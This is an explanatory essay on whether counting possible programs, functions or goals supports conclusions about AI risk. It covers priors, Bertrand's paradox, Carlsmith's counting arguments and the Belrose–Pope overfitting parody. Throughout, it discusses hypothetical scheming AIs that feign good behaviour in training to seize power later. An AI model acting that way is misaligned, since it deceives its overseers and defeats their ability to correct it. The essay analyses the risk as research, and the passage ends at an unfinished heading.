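# Uniform priors over programs and learned distributions: what drives conclusions about AI risk

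## What it means to draw a program at random

Several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would endanger humanity start from the claim that, of all the computer programs that could carry out some very hard task, such as inventing a way to emulate a human brain on a computer, most would be catastrophic to run. The conclusion is that the program a company eventually builds will probably be catastrophic too.

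Suppose the claim about most programs is correct. The conclusion would follow if companies chose programs at random, with each equally likely. But companies train AI systems on data they select, correct the results, and test the systems before release, and each of these steps makes some programs more likely than others. How much of the conclusion depends on which programs are possible, and how much on the probabilities assigned to them?

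People who work on AI risk have argued about this for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that AIs built with methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones, according to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by their critics. Rob Bensinger (2023) described a similar worry in terms of a plan drawn at random in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether training would produce schemers, meaning AIs that behave well in training to gain power later for their own goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied to Carlsmith in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger answered them with a version of the argument that he thinks is sound. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, disagreed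 with Bensinger in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions whether AIs with many different goals would all tend to seek power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

### Space, prior and conditioning

A program space is the set of all programs in a stated language. For example, with 128 characters to choose from, the number of possible text files of exactly one million characters has about 2.1 million digits. Nearly all of these files are gibberish, and the ones that a Python interpreter will run make up a program space. The space doesn't include probabilities for its programs, just as a list of surnames doesn't show how many people have each one.

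A prior assigns a probability to each member of the space before a given piece of evidence is considered. A uniform prior gives every member of a finite set the same probability. No uniform prior exists for an infinite list of programs, because probabilities must add up to 1, while equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zeros would add up to zero. Other priors favour some programs over others. Under a length prior, for instance, a program's weight halves with each added bit of length.

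The word "random" does not identify which of these is meant. Pope complained in a reply to Bensinger that anyone can describe any training process as random sampling, whatever its prior. He wrote that an argument for disaster therefore has to specify the prior and show how it differs from the one behind human learning.

Conditioning on success means keeping only the programs that achieve a stated task and rescaling their probabilities so that they add up to one. Turner describes the procedure in Bensinger's argument as rejection sampling, in which we draw programs from the prior one at a time and discard each one that fails the task, until one succeeds.

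Conditioning on the programs that work has two effects. First, it removes the failures from the calculation. If 999,000 programs in a set of a million do nothing, their harmlessness is irrelevant, because the question is about the thousand that work. Second, it leaves the relative weights of those thousand unchanged, so a program that was twice as probable as another before conditioning is still twice as probable afterwards.

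### Programs, functions and parameters

Arguments about random AIs easily conflate the spaces of programs, functions and parameters. A program is a piece of code. A mathematical function assigns an output to every possible input, whatever code computes it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and parameter space contains every possible setting of them for a given network design. Engineers usually call these numbers weights, but in this debate "weight" can also mean the probability that a prior gives to a program.

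Parameters matter because training them produces the program that does an AI system's work, which developers do not write by hand. Developers write a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on its parameters (billions of them, in a language model), and give those parameters random starting values. Training then adjusts them. The network produces an output for an example, and a loss function measures the gap between that output and the desired one as a single number, the loss. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Suppose a network multiplies its input by its only parameter, *w*, and the input 2 should give 6. If the loss is (2*w* − 6)² and *w* starts at 1, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. Moving *w* against the slope by 0.05 times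 the slope's size brings *w* to 1.8 and the loss down to 5.76. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. Different starting values or a different order of batches can therefore lead to a different trained network.

Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and so can many programs (adding a comment changes a program's code but not its behaviour). A prior that is uniform over one space is therefore generally not uniform over another. For example, a toy network might have two parameters, each either 0 or 1, and multiply its input by both. Three of the four settings turn every input into zero, and the remaining one returns the input unchanged. A uniform prior over parameter settings gives the zero function a probability of 75%, while a uniform prior over the two functions gives it 50%. One reply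 to Belrose and Pope made the general point that simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings.

In realistic cases the gap between the spaces is enormous. Belrose and Pope consider a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Fixing the correct answers to the 992 problems in the training set shortens that number by only 4,267 digits. The share of the remaining functions that also get more than half of the unseen problems right was too small for the high-precision software they tried. Yet real networks trained on those 992 problems do generalise to new ones.

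So training does not draw uniformly from the functions that fit the data, but this does not rule out a roughly uniform draw from the *parameter settings* that fit the data. The two draws would give functions very different probabilities. One commenter on Bensinger's essay described the second as re-initialising a network at random, over and over, until its parameters happen to give a low loss.

Networks with similar parameters can also compute very different functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training set but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Their parameters were nevertheless close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5% on the same test. Gradient descent can therefore reach networks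 that fail to generalise, and these can lie close to networks that generalise well, but we cannot infer from their existence how often gradient descent will find them.

### The odds among successful programs

Take a finite set of programs that all achieve the task, and call a program harmful if running it would cause the catastrophe in question. To get the odds of harm, add up the prior weights of the harmful programs and divide by the sum for the harmless ones. Each sum equals a count multiplied by an average, which gives:

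> odds of harmful to harmless = (number harmful / number harmless) × (mean prior weight of harmful / mean prior weight of harmless)

For a given task and definition of "harmful", the fraction to the left of the multiplication sign describes the space of programs. The fraction on the right describes the prior over those programs.

Suppose that 1,000 programs succeed, of which 990 are harmful and 10 are harmless. A uniform prior gives every program the same weight, so the odds of harm are 99 to 1 and the probability of harm is 99%. If the counts stay the same but each harmless program has 1,000 times the weight of each harmful one, the odds become 99 × 1/1,000, or 0.099 to 1, and the probability of harm falls to about 9%.

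| Weight of each harmless program relative to each harmful one | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

Under a length prior, a difference of ten bits gives the shorter program about 1,000 times the weight of the longer one, since each bit doubles the ratio. But this factor can just as well favour the harmful programs, and the probability of harm then rises from 99% to 99.999%. Anyone who relies on the prior to argue that harm is unlikely has to show that harmless programs get enough extra weight to outweigh the greater number of harmful ones. If harmful programs outnumbered harmless ones by a trillion to one, a thousandfold advantage for the harmless ones would still leave the odds of harm at a billion to one.

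The same formula works for plans, goals or parameter settings, with volumes in place of counts where the space is continuous. The counts and weights must come from the same space. In the toy network above, each of the two functions counts once, but combining that count with a uniform prior over parameter settings would wrongly imply that they are equally likely.

### Two meanings of "learned distribution"

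Critics of the lottery picture often reply that the relevant probabilities are learned, which could refer to either of two distributions. If a developer repeated its whole process, from choosing the data to running the final tests, the resulting models would differ somewhat. The induced distribution is the distribution over those trained models. Each trained model also assigns probabilities to the texts it might write or the actions it might take, and these make up its output distribution.

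A commenter under Turner's post drew much the same distinction. The commenter said that whether a particular AI kills people on the way to some achievement depends on what sort of AI it is. For the AIs that come out of an "AI-generating process", such as several laboratories racing one another, it depends on the sort of process.

The difference matters when a model acts many times. One process might produce models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster every time they act, independently of their earlier actions. Another might produce 99 perfectly safe models for every one that causes a disaster every time it acts. In both cases, a random action by a random model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Over 1,000 actions, however, a model from the first process has a more than 99.99% chance of causing at least one disaster, while a random model from the second has a 99% chance of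 causing none.

The evidence about a model's outputs also differs from the evidence about the induced distribution. Researchers can sample a finished model's outputs many times, though only in the situations they think to try. Nobody retrains a frontier model a thousand times to see how the results vary, so claims about the induced distribution of large systems are based on smaller networks, a few training runs, or theory.

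To assess whether the AI a developer builds will be harmful, the formula should use the weights from the induced distribution. A prior such as the uniform or length prior is a guess at those weights, made without looking closely at the developer. The formula should use the output distribution instead when the question is whether a plan this AI proposes will be harmful.

### When the space drives a conclusion

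If the program space contains no harmless program that can achieve the task, the probability of harm given success is 100% under every prior that allows success. Turner offers torturing everyone forever as a plausible example of such a task. But if even one harmless program succeeds, some priors make harm improbable, such as one that puts nearly all its weight on that program. Requiring a conclusion to hold under every conceivable prior would therefore rule out almost any claim about risk, while requiring it to hold under only one would allow almost any claim.

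A usable test in between is to vary the prior across a stated, reasonable family. The space drives a conclusion to the extent that the conclusion holds across the family, and the prior drives it to the extent that it changes. In the example with 990 harmful programs, if the family includes only priors under which the mean weights of harmful and harmless programs differ by at most a factor of ten, the probability of harm stays above 90%, so the space drives the conclusion that harm is likely. If the family allows factors of up to 1,000, the probability ranges from 9% to 99.999%, so the prior drives the conclusion. Because the answer depends on the family, an argument has to state the family and defend it.

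The commenter under Turner's post gave an example from physics in which the test clearly favours the space. A sliding door connects two equal containers of gas, and somebody wants to close it with more than 55% of the particles on the left. They will fail, basically because very few arrangements of the particles are so lopsided. With only 10,000 particles, each independently equally likely to be on either side, the chance is below one in 10²¹. Altering the prior a little makes no difference. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and even if each had a 52% chance of being on the left, the probability of exceeding 55% would be negligible. To succeed, one would need something like a device that tracks individual particles and opens and shuts the door to let them through in one direction only.

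The commenter suggested that AI might be similar. Perhaps most million-character Python programs that lead to a device for uploading human minds would also kill everyone, and perhaps this is a good first explanation of why a real attempt would go badly. Turner replied that it is wrong to blame the space of programs and "not … the way we generate distributions over those programs". The commenter agreed that a deadly program would be a fault in how people generated the distribution, but maintained that blaming the space can still be fair, with a uniform or length prior left implicit, as it is with the gas. Neither claimed to have shown that AI development resembles the gas in the relevant way. There is at least one reason to doubt that it does, which is that people design a training process to change the odds, unlike an ordinary sliding door. Whether training changes them enough depends on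 how heavily deadly programs outnumber safe ones and on what training favours.

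## Why counting programs does not yield probabilities by itself

Even if we proved that harmful programs outnumber harmless ones by a trillion to one, we still wouldn't know how probable harm is, because some programs could be more probable than others. People who argue from such numbers usually rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. For instance, it gives each face of a die a probability of one-sixth. This lets them make a counting argument, an inference from "more possibilities have property X" to "X is likely".

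### Equal weights on an endless list

Adding a comment to any program makes a longer one, so a list of all programs never ends, and no uniform prior over it exists. (Equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity, and zeros to zero.)

We also can't say that "most" programs on the list are harmful, because if there are infinitely many harmful and harmless programs, their shares depend on the order of the list. If we order the programs so that two harmful ones follow every harmless one, the share of harmful programs approaches two-thirds as we read down the list. If we reorder the same programs so that two harmless ones follow every harmful one, it approaches one-third.

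A cap on length makes a uniform prior possible again because the set of programs is then finite. If programs are strings of 1 to *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 2 of them, and slightly more than half have the maximum length (1,024 out of 2,046 when *L* is 10). Raising the cap by ten bits leaves all the earlier programs with about 0.1% of the probability between them. The imbalance is greater for text files that use a 128-character alphabet. More than 99% of the possible files with up to a million characters have exactly a million. Only some strings are valid programs, so the true shares depend on the language, but long programs will vastly outnumber short ones in languages that allow comments.

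A uniform prior over programs up to a maximum length therefore puts most of its probability on programs near that length, and the choice of maximum determines which programs those are. Sometimes the hardware sets the maximum. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Scheming AIs* that a real computer can store only finitely many settings of a network's parameters, so those settings can literally be counted. He says the space of possible goals seems infinite and needs a measure (a rule that assigns sizes to regions) rather than a count.

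A huge count can show, without any prior, that something exists. In a 2008 passage that Gyges quotes in *Counting Arguments and AI*, Yudkowsky considers every mind whose makeup fits into a trillion bits. He says any generalisation about all of them has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified". A single mind that didn't fit the generalisation would refute it, even if nobody would ever build that mind. But we can't infer from the number of possible minds which ones people will build.

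### Bertrand's chords

Working in a bounded space does not settle what to count either. The standard example comes from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked in 1889 how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on that circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle.

If the circle has a radius of 1, the chord is longer whenever it passes within 1/2 of the centre. Here are three ways to choose it that all look fair. (For the one with endpoints, turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the chord's first endpoint.)

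| What gets equal weight | When the chord is longer than the side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the second endpoint around the circle | It lands on the third of the circle between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Distances of the chord from the centre, along a radius | The distance is less than 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Positions of the chord's midpoint inside the circle | It lands in the inner disc of radius 1/2, a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

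All three methods cover the same chords, and none relies on a reason to favour some chords over others. They give different answers because equal intervals of one quantity do not correspond to equal intervals of another. For example, the inner half of a radius is half its length, but the disc it sweeps out has only a quarter of the full circle's area.

Authors still disagree about the lesson of Bertrand's paradox. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, writes that the principle of indifference has no rigorous formulation in ordinary probability theory, where it is only a rule of thumb that tends to produce apparent paradoxes. He builds a formal logic in which he can state it rigorously, and uses Bertrand's problem as one of his examples. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle, arguing that the problem has a unique answer once it is stated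 unambiguously and indifference is applied at the level where the randomising happens. The answer then comes from knowing how the chord is made. Spinning a fair pointer twice to pick the endpoints gives a long chord a third of the time, while scattering darts evenly over the disc and using each hit as a midpoint gives one a quarter of the time.

"Most AIs" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean most programs, most functions, most parameter settings or most goals.

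### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

The best-developed counting argument about AI compares models that would all earn high reward in training. Reward is the score that training uses to reinforce behaviour, and an episode is, roughly, the period whose results affect that score. Carlsmith sets the argument out as follows:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, a non-schemer has to want those coins, or something that goes very closely with them, or the reward itself.
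2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode. A model that wants paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, could collect coins now in order to gain power later. (This assumes that scheming is a good strategy for such a model.)
3. In this sense, there are more schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to select a schemer.

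Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he does not rely on it. Its conclusion follows if SGD is equally likely to select any individual model, or if we know so little about SGD that we treat all the models as equally likely. But SGD might favour a whole class of models. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we count restaurants, the chance that he ate Mexican food is 1 in 11. If we have no idea which cuisine he prefers, we may want to start closer to 1 in 2. Carlsmith doesn't think the number of restaurants is entirely irrelevant, since ten restaurants will vary more in quality than one.

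He also warns that counting possibilities tends to leave out how some of them get selected. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but people can build one because they choose how to arrange the parts. Gyges similarly compares arguments for AI doom with creationist arguments that treat a protein as if all its parts had to come together at once. The proteins behind red and green colour vision are about 96% similar, so one is easy to make from the other, even if it would be very unlikely to arise from scratch.

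To show how fast selection can work, Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, a ratio he stresses is made up. If each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps could overcome those odds, and training a very large model may take more than a million. But the halvings help only if they remove schemers faster than non-schemers. Both kinds of model earn high reward by assumption, so the difference would have to come from somewhat higher reward for one kind or from SGD's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Carlsmith thinks SGD may well favor non-schemers even if they are somewhat harder to find, because schemers have to do extra reasoning.

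The version that actually moves him is the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy for long-term goals.
2. So, without some further story about why training won't select a schemer, the possibility should get substantial weight.

In Carlsmith's hazy counting argument, the number of possible schemers makes scheming a serious candidate but does not determine its probability. He contrasts scheming with the case of a model that games its training because it wants the staff who developed it to get raises. This could happen in principle, but only one odd goal leads to it, so he wouldn't give it significant weight just because he can't explain why it wouldn't happen. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal, and he wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him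 partly because the people around him take it seriously.

### A counting argument against learning

Belrose and Pope answered with a parody. They kept the form of the strict argument but changed its subject from scheming to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples and then does badly on new ones:

1. Networks have to compute fairly specific functions to generalise beyond their training data.
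2. Networks that overfit can do almost anything on data they have not seen.
3. In this sense, there are more models that overfit than models that generalise.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a model that overfits.

Before deep learning took off, people commonly expected any model with more parameters than data points to overfit. A popular 2006 textbook gave the example of polynomials. Infinitely many polynomials pass exactly through a given set of points, but almost all of them are badly wrong elsewhere.

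The numerical example is the addition task with 992 training problems. If a function is drawn uniformly from all those that get these problems right, its answers to the rest are independent guesses among 19,999 possible sums. On average it gets about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems right, or 0.005%. The chance that it gets more than half right is roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million. Anyone who gives every function equal weight should therefore expect almost every trained network to overfit.

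Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained the networks for *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. These were small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, trained on between 144 and 1,008 addition problems. The graph for 992 problems averages more than 600 runs with different random seeds. It plots cross-entropy on test problems, a penalty that shrinks as a network assigns more probability to the right answer. Because cross-entropy is not the share of right answers, the graph alone does not show that the networks pass the 50% mark.

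But the experiments conflict with a uniform draw over functions even without that figure. Performance on unseen problems improved with the number of training problems, and the curve became steeper at around 415. Under a uniform draw, answers to unseen problems would be independent guesses, so extra training problems would not help. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks usually generalise better, even though they can represent more functions, most of which fail on the test set.

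### What the parody leaves standing

The parody refutes the practice of giving equal weight to every function that fits the training data, but Caballero and colleagues' network could compute only a minute fraction of the functions it counts. Belrose and Pope estimate that it takes about 179 megabytes to specify one of these functions, while the published network design implies roughly 200,000 parameters, which is less than one megabyte at 32 bits each. Belrose and Pope state their conclusion for the functions that a network *can* represent, but they count all functions. Most representable functions that fit the training data probably overfit as well, but this count doesn't establish that.

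Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that serious counting arguments were never about functions. Greenblatt called the comparison with overfitting a strawman. He pointed out that people who make these arguments nearly always talk about bits and complexity, which refer to description length. He also doubted that a uniform draw from all functions makes sense.

Hubinger replied with a count of programs. Many programs compute the same straight line, because anyone can add comments to the shortest one, whereas a program that memorises every data point has less room for comments because it must store the points. Similarly, in a file of exactly a million characters, a program that adds two numbers needs fewer than a hundred characters, and the rest can be any comment. A program that stores 992 answers in a table needs thousands, and every character it uses divides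 the number of possible comments by up to 128. So a uniform prior over such files gives programs that add far more weight than tables, and someone who used it would expect networks to generalise. Counting parameter settings can also favour generalisation, if many settings compute the functions that generalise.

Pope denied that he and Belrose had attacked a strawman, and quoted a talk in which Hubinger asked "how many models are in each model class?" and answered that the deceptive class has the most. Pope argued that the count matters only if the models have roughly similar prior weights, and that Hubinger was therefore relying on something close to a uniform prior over ways of specifying a goal. This is a fair criticism of the talk, although it does not show that Hubinger was counting functions. Greenblatt agreed that the talk was sloppy, but thought one could repair the argument by asking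 how many bits it takes to single out each class among a network's random starting parameters.

Nobody has made that repair. Turner wrote that it would require estimating how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. By his account, Hubinger agrees that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to make such arguments effectively. The parody therefore doesn't rule out counting over programs and parameters, but the important numbers for that method are missing.

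Once the possibilities have unequal weights, it is also unclear what counting them contributes. A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is close to 60%. If every bias was equally likely before the flips, the range from 57% to 63% covers only 6% of the scale but has about 95% of the probability afterward. Somebody replied that we can still count if we multiply each number by the relative probability. That is correct, but the reviewer had already complained that the term "counting argument" is confusing if it covers any correct calculation with probabilities.

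### What explains what

Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference itself, not only its use on functions. They say it holds for coins and dice because people design them that way. If we applied it to the angles at which a die comes to rest, we would wrongly expect dice to end up balanced on their corners.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a restriction for such cases in *Paradox Lost*, which Belrose and Pope quote. If one variable explains another, the initial probabilities for the second must come from those for the first. For example, a driver covers 100 kilometres at a steady speed between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, so the trip takes between one and two hours. Equal weight on all travel times gives a probability of 1/2 that it takes less than an hour and a half. Equal weight on all speeds gives 2/3. The speed explains the time, so under Huemer's rule the answer is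 2/3. The rule also helps with the die, because its orientation as it leaves the hand helps to explain how it lands. Equal weight on those orientations gives each face of a symmetrical die a probability of one-sixth and the corners almost none.

Huemer's rule could defend the argument about scheming against the parody about overfitting. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, the rule might let us spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and overfitting is a matter of behaviour. Belrose and Pope don't accept the rule, but they also reply that behaviour is more fundamental than goals. They see a goal as a description that people give to patterns in what a system does, and they think training is unlikely to produce a separate component for goals.

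A network's goals and behaviour ultimately result from its random starting parameters, its data, the order of the data and the training algorithm. Developers choose some of these, and a random number generator supplies the rest from distributions that the developers know. We therefore have little need to treat possibilities as equally likely for lack of information. The difficulty is working out what training produces from these ingredients. According to experiments that Carlsmith discusses, training in some settings acts roughly like drawing starting parameters repeatedly until a network fits the data. We are also unsure what developers will choose for systems that nobody has built yet, but we can look at what developers do now.

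A May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong compared choosing what to count with choosing a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, which is about 14 times its size. The essay's author argued that anyone who reasons about "the space of goals" has similarly flattened complicated minds onto something simpler, which can badly distort the proportions.

A commenter objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny area on almost any map unless the mapmaker put in a lot of specific information to enlarge them. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces clever animals with legs. The commenter has a point, because a conclusion that holds under many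 different priors is stronger than one that holds under a single prior. But training puts in a lot of specific information, so a family of priors that leaves it out may not contain anything like the distribution that training induces. The comparison with evolution does not show that training favours friendly goals, and the author said only that we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that does.

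### Whether scheming is therefore unlikely

Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give very low credence to spontaneous scheming, "perhaps 0.1% or less", but rejecting the principle of indifference is not enough to justify that figure. Rejecting it removes one reason to think that scheming is likely. Anyone who relied on that reason should lower their estimate, but how far depends on their other beliefs. Moving from even odds to 0.1% requires evidence that is about a thousand times as probable if AIs don't scheme as if they do. Starting from even odds also relies on the principle of indifference, applied to "it happens or it doesn't", a division that Belrose and Pope mock.

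They do offer some positive evidence. They say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. They also note that the parts of the brain that process language don't scheme. They make these points "very briefly" and promise more detail in a later post. As stated, the points don't seem strong enough to justify a factor of a thousand.

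One could instead argue that scheming is a very specific hypothesis and so deserves little credence until something supports it. Carlsmith lends this view some support. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and pursue reward as a route to power, which strikes him as "a fairly specific story". If each of these had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.1%, but at 50% each it would be 12.5%, so the low figure depends on the chance we give each step. Also, a specific hypothesis is one that covers few of the possibilities, so inferring that it is improbable because it is specific is a counting argument.

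Other reasons to consider scheming don't involve counting. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed that job-seekers, test-takers and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. Another replied that people already have the kind of reasoning this takes, and that whether AIs will develop it is the question in dispute. This exchange is a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously, but it is far from enough to establish a probability.

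The writer who made the map comparison was reluctant to give a number. The commenter tried to extract one with an imaginary bet about a world whose fate wouldn't affect the bettor, who would win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spared everyone there and pay one cent if it didn't. Refusing seems absurd, but accepting implies only that the bettor thinks the chance of survival is better than about one in 100 billion. The writer said they would hesitate to bet at close to even odds and grow more willing as the odds became more extreme, which is how someone with a wide range of probabilities might act. They still accepted that a counting argument is some evidence, but thought it should move us less the less its way of counting resembles how developers train these systems.

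## How length priors turn random bits into a preference for simplicity

No uniform prior over all programs exists, so people usually use a length prior instead, in which each added bit halves a program's weight. Tossing a fair coin for each bit of a program produces the same weights, so nobody has to add the bias toward short programs deliberately.

### From coin tosses to weights

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run, once someone has translated it into the machine's language. In this thought experiment, the machine reads an endless tape from left to right, and a fair coin toss sets each bit on the tape to zero or one. When the machine has read a complete program, it stops reading and runs it.

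The machine can recognise a complete program only if its language is self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. If 10 is a program, 101 can't be one. A crude way to make any set of texts self-delimiting is to write every bit twice and finish with 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) mention this method in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. It more than doubles the length of every text, and other methods produce shorter encodings.

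The machine runs a particular program of *n* bits if the first *n* tosses happen to match it, which has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program has half that. Two different programs can't both match the start of one tape, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities belong to events that exclude one another, so their sum can't exceed 1. This is Kraft's inequality:

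> the sum of 2^(−length of *p*), over all programs *p* in a self-delimiting language, is at most 1

A language whose only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111 has weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. With the doubled bits, the weights of all possible texts add up to 1/2, because on half of all tapes the meaningless pair 10 appears before the closing 01. If every string of bits were a program, the weights of the strings of each length would add up to 1, so the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

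We can also picture a tape as a number between 0 and 1 by writing "0." in front of it and reading it in binary. The tapes that begin with 10 are the numbers from 1/2 to 3/4, and each program of *n* bits has its own stretch of width 2⁻ⁿ. Tossing the coins amounts to choosing a point between 0 and 1 uniformly, so a shorter program has more weight because its stretch is wider.

### Programs and their outputs

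The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it and then halts. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a 16-character Python program can print it. That program takes 119 bits at seven bits per character, including an extra character to mark the end. Most strings have no program much shorter than they are. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, and each produces at most one output, so fewer than one in 1,024 *n*-bit strings can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

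The universal prior gives each output the total weight of all the programs that produce it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain it with a monkey at a keyboard. If the monkey types zeros and ones directly, the chance that its first million keystrokes are all ones is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If it types a program instead, on a machine that reads Python, the chance of getting a million ones is at least 2⁻¹¹⁹. (They use the name "Length Prior" for a distribution over directly typed strings, but a length prior over *programs* leads to the second result.)

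An output's total weight can exceed the weight of its shortest program. Suppose one output has a single program of 10 bits, while another has eight programs of 12 bits and none shorter. The first output has a total weight of 1/1,024 and the second has 8/4,096, or 1/512, so the output with the longer shortest program is twice as likely. Leonid Levin's coding theorem limits such reversals by showing that, on any given universal machine, an output's total weight is at most a fixed multiple of the weight of its shortest program. Roughly, if an output has a great many programs, that fact can be used to describe it briefly.

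Solomonoff induction uses these weights for prediction. It keeps the programs that reproduce the data so far, rescales their weights and adds up the weights behind each possible next output, which is the same as conditioning on success. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, gives the example of a box that has printed 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The next number is probably 13, but a more complicated rule might match the Fibonacci sequence for a while and then diverge. If a 20-bit program predicts 13 and the only other surviving program is 23 bits long and predicts something else, the probability of 13 is 8/9, or 89%.

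Nobody can carry out this procedure exactly, because no general method can tell whether a running program will ever halt. We can only approximate the universal prior from below, by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that halts. Ray Solomonoff's construction is therefore an ideal to compare real methods with. Arbital compares it to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which came 47 years before a computer beat the world champion.

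### Uniform weight on strings of one length

The preference for simplicity appears even when the tape is finite. Suppose all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits have equal weight, and a machine reads as many bits as it needs and ignores the rest. If the first 5 bits are enough to produce one behaviour, the other 15 can be anything, so 32,768 strings lead to that behaviour. If another behaviour takes 12 bits, only 8 are free, and 256 strings lead to it. The simpler behaviour is therefore 128 times as likely.

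A length prior gives the same ratio, since 2⁻⁵ is 128 times 2⁻¹². The ratio is the same whether the strings have 30 bits or a million, because each extra bit doubles both counts. The uniform prior over million-character files likewise favoured addition programs over tables of answers, because a shorter program left more room for padding such as comments.

Random bits favour simple behaviours only if the language allows padding. Suppose a program is a table of answers to three yes-or-no questions about a fixed list of cases, with one bit for each answer and no bits left over. Every behaviour then has exactly one program, so a uniform prior over programs is also uniform over behaviours, and simple tables get no advantage. Belrose and Pope count addition functions in the same way, with each complete table of answers as one possibility, however regular or irregular it is.

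Hubinger objected to that count in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He compared a program that needs *n* bits with one that needs 2*n* bits for its basic logic and another *m* bits to determine what it does on new inputs. Counting behaviours makes the second kind look more common, because there are 2ᵐ ways to fill in those last bits. Hubinger called this an inverse simplicity prior. But in strings of 2*n* + *m* bits, the *n*-bit program leaves *n* + *m* bits open, which don't affect what it does but multiply the number of strings that contain it.

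### Fitting a line

Hubinger used the example of a straight line in an exercise where the task is to find the mistake in an argument. The argument is that there is only one way to implement the line but many ways to memorise the data points, so memorising should have more total weight. Belrose and Pope would reject the step from "more ways" to "more likely". Hubinger accepts that step if one counts every way of writing each program. He thinks the mistake is the claim that there is only one way to implement the line, because the shortest program leaves room for comments, so many programs can compute it.

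Some invented sizes illustrate how much difference this makes. Suppose each string has 100 bits. A program for the line uses 30 bits and ignores the other 70. Memorising ten points uses 70 bits, 7 per point, and the remaining 30 determine the answers everywhere else.

| | Line | Memorised points |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to fit the data | 30 | 70 |
| Different behaviours | 1 | 2³⁰, about a billion |
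| Strings for each behaviour | 2⁷⁰ | 1 |
| Strings in total | 2⁷⁰ | 2³⁰ |

Counting behaviours favours memorising by a billion to one, but counting strings favours the line by 2⁴⁰ to one, or about a trillion to one. An eleventh point on the line would multiply the line's advantage by 128, because the table would need 7 more bits and the line would need none.

The data don't have to be perfectly regular either. If one of the ten points lies off the line, a program can describe the line, identify the exception in 4 bits and store its value in 7. The total is 41 bits, still 29 fewer than the table. The advantage disappears only when there are so many exceptions that the program needs as many bits as the table.

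The exercise assumes that the language allows padding and has a short program for a line. It doesn't show that neural networks weight their solutions in this way, which is an empirical question.

### Whether fair coins amount to indifference

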